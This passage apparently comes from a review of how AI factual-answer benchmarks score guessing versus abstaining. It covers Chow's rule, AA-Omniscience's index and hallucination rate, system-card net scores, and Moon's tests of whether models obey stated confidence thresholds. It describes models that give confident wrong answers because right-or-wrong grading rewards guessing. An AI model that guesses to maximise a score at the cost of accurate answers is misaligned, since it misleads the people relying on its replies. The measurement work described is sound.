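This is Chow's rule with the penalties written as points. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying the result by 1 − t converts points to penalties without changing which choice is best. A correct answer then has a penalty of 0, a wrong one 1 and an abstention 1 − t. Under Chow's rule, the machine answers if its confidence exceeds 1 minus the penalty for abstaining, so the threshold is t. Right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where abstaining is penalized as much as an error and Chow's machine would never reject a character.

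The paper does not cite Chow. Its precedents are exams such as older versions of the American SAT and India's JEE, which deducted marks for wrong answers. The 1950s arithmetic seems to have reached this proposal through exam rules and SimpleQA's penalty score, not the literature on abstention.

Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to state the threshold t, because otherwise developers would have to guess how much caution a test rewards. With a stated threshold, one model can in principle be best at every setting by answering more when t is low and less when it is high. They call this behavioural calibration, and it can be tested by checking whether the model makes the right decisions at each threshold, without asking it to state a probability.

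### Objections to the diagnosis and the remedy

The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong tests reward guessing, but not that the tests cause models to guess. There is good evidence that training rewards affect guessing. Kang and colleagues had found that whether models guessed or abstained on unfamiliar questions depended on the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning, and the results from Tülu 3 agree. Public leaderboards are less directly linked to those rewards. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined to answer 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75%, although their developers faced the same popular benchmarks. The developers' own training choices must therefore account for much of the difference.

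A penalty also influences a model's answers only through its confidence. If a model is 95% confident in a popular misconception, it should still answer at a threshold of 0.9, and it will lose nine points each time. The penalty may give developers a reason to make that confidence more accurate, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. It would have little effect on the persistent errors Kim and colleagues describe, which survive every rewording of the question.

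Someone must also choose the threshold t. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which differs between a quiz question and a medical prescription. Kalai and colleagues thought this impractical for a general test and accepted somewhat arbitrary thresholds. They also acknowledged that three grades are too few, because some errors are worse than others and a model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. Access to a search engine does not remove the problem, because the same grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

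### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put the penalty for wrong answers into a regularly updated ranking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It cites SimpleQA's penalty score and *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The instructions tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

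With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the two main measures are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The index is SimpleQA's score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so it rewards answering when the model is more than 50% confident. Among questions the model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the percentage on which it gave a false answer instead of a partial one or an abstention.

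Suppose three models answer 100 questions each and give no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model D | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 60% | 33% |
| Model E | 98 | 2 | 0 | 96 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Model C has more right answers than Model D but a lower index because it also has 30 more wrong ones. Model D's hallucination rate and selective risk are equal only by coincidence. Its hallucination rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it did not get right, and its selective risk is 20 wrong answers out of the 60 questions it attempted. Model E got only 2 of its 100 answers wrong, so its selective risk is 2%, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it never abstained.

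Selective risk is the probability that an answer a model gives is wrong. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so it is a weak guide to how far to trust an answer. Jackson and colleagues placed Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models, and its hallucination rate of 26% was one of the lowest. But its accuracy was only 16%, and 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

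When the test appeared, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that answered no questions would have come fourth, though every model tested attempted at least 42% of them.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. It calls the index "Net Score" and defines the hallucination rate as before. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

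The two kinds of grading still rank different models first. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead under right-or-wrong grading because it had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its Net Score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It therefore gave roughly nine fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1 per hundred questions.

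### System cards

Developers use a similar score in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the company asked the model factual questions without web access and graded the replies as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main measure was correct answers minus incorrect ones, as in AA-Omniscience.

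Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on such questions than Mythos 5. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score (correct minus incorrect) is slightly lower. The net score changes little because it gives an answer with an even chance of being right the same expected value as an abstention. The share of abstentions should also be reported, because the change matters to anyone who finds a wrong answer much more harmful than no answer.

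### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Stating a threshold helps only if models act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether they do, using 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Unlike Kalai and colleagues, Moon cites Chow, El-Yaniv and Wiener, and Geifman and El-Yaniv.

The rule came from a 2026 journal version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, which uses a simpler scale. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering is again better only if the probability of being right exceeds t. According to Moon, four frontier models in that paper abstained more as t rose, but all four scored below a model that never answers when t was 0.75 or 0.9.

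Moon used short trivia questions and stated the rule with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the 12 models abstained.

| Instructions | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at a higher threshold. Without the extra line, these models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. The line had a very large effect, and it raised abstention even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A developer who saw abstention jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that a model was obeying the threshold, when it was mostly responding to the wording. On average, the models also abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of the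 questions.

The models might have followed the rule but had poor estimates of their chances. To check this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still hardly changed how often they abstained on the trivia questions.

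Moon cites an earlier study by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in which larger, stronger models partly complied, abstaining more as the stated threshold rose but not matching it. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The failure of small open models to follow the rule is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, though neither group has been shown to follow it closely.

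Training helped somewhat. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not used in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But when the prompt also asked for short replies, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from about 5%.

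Moon's model always answered, and a program, as in Chow's work, showed the answer only if P(True), recalibrated on graded answers, exceeded a threshold t. When the graded answers came from the same datasets as the test, the program showed 46% of answers at t = 0.5, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75 it showed 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 it showed 4%, of which 89% were right. Moon then recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA alone and used it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. At t = 0.75, the program showed 29% of answers and scored below a system that never answers.
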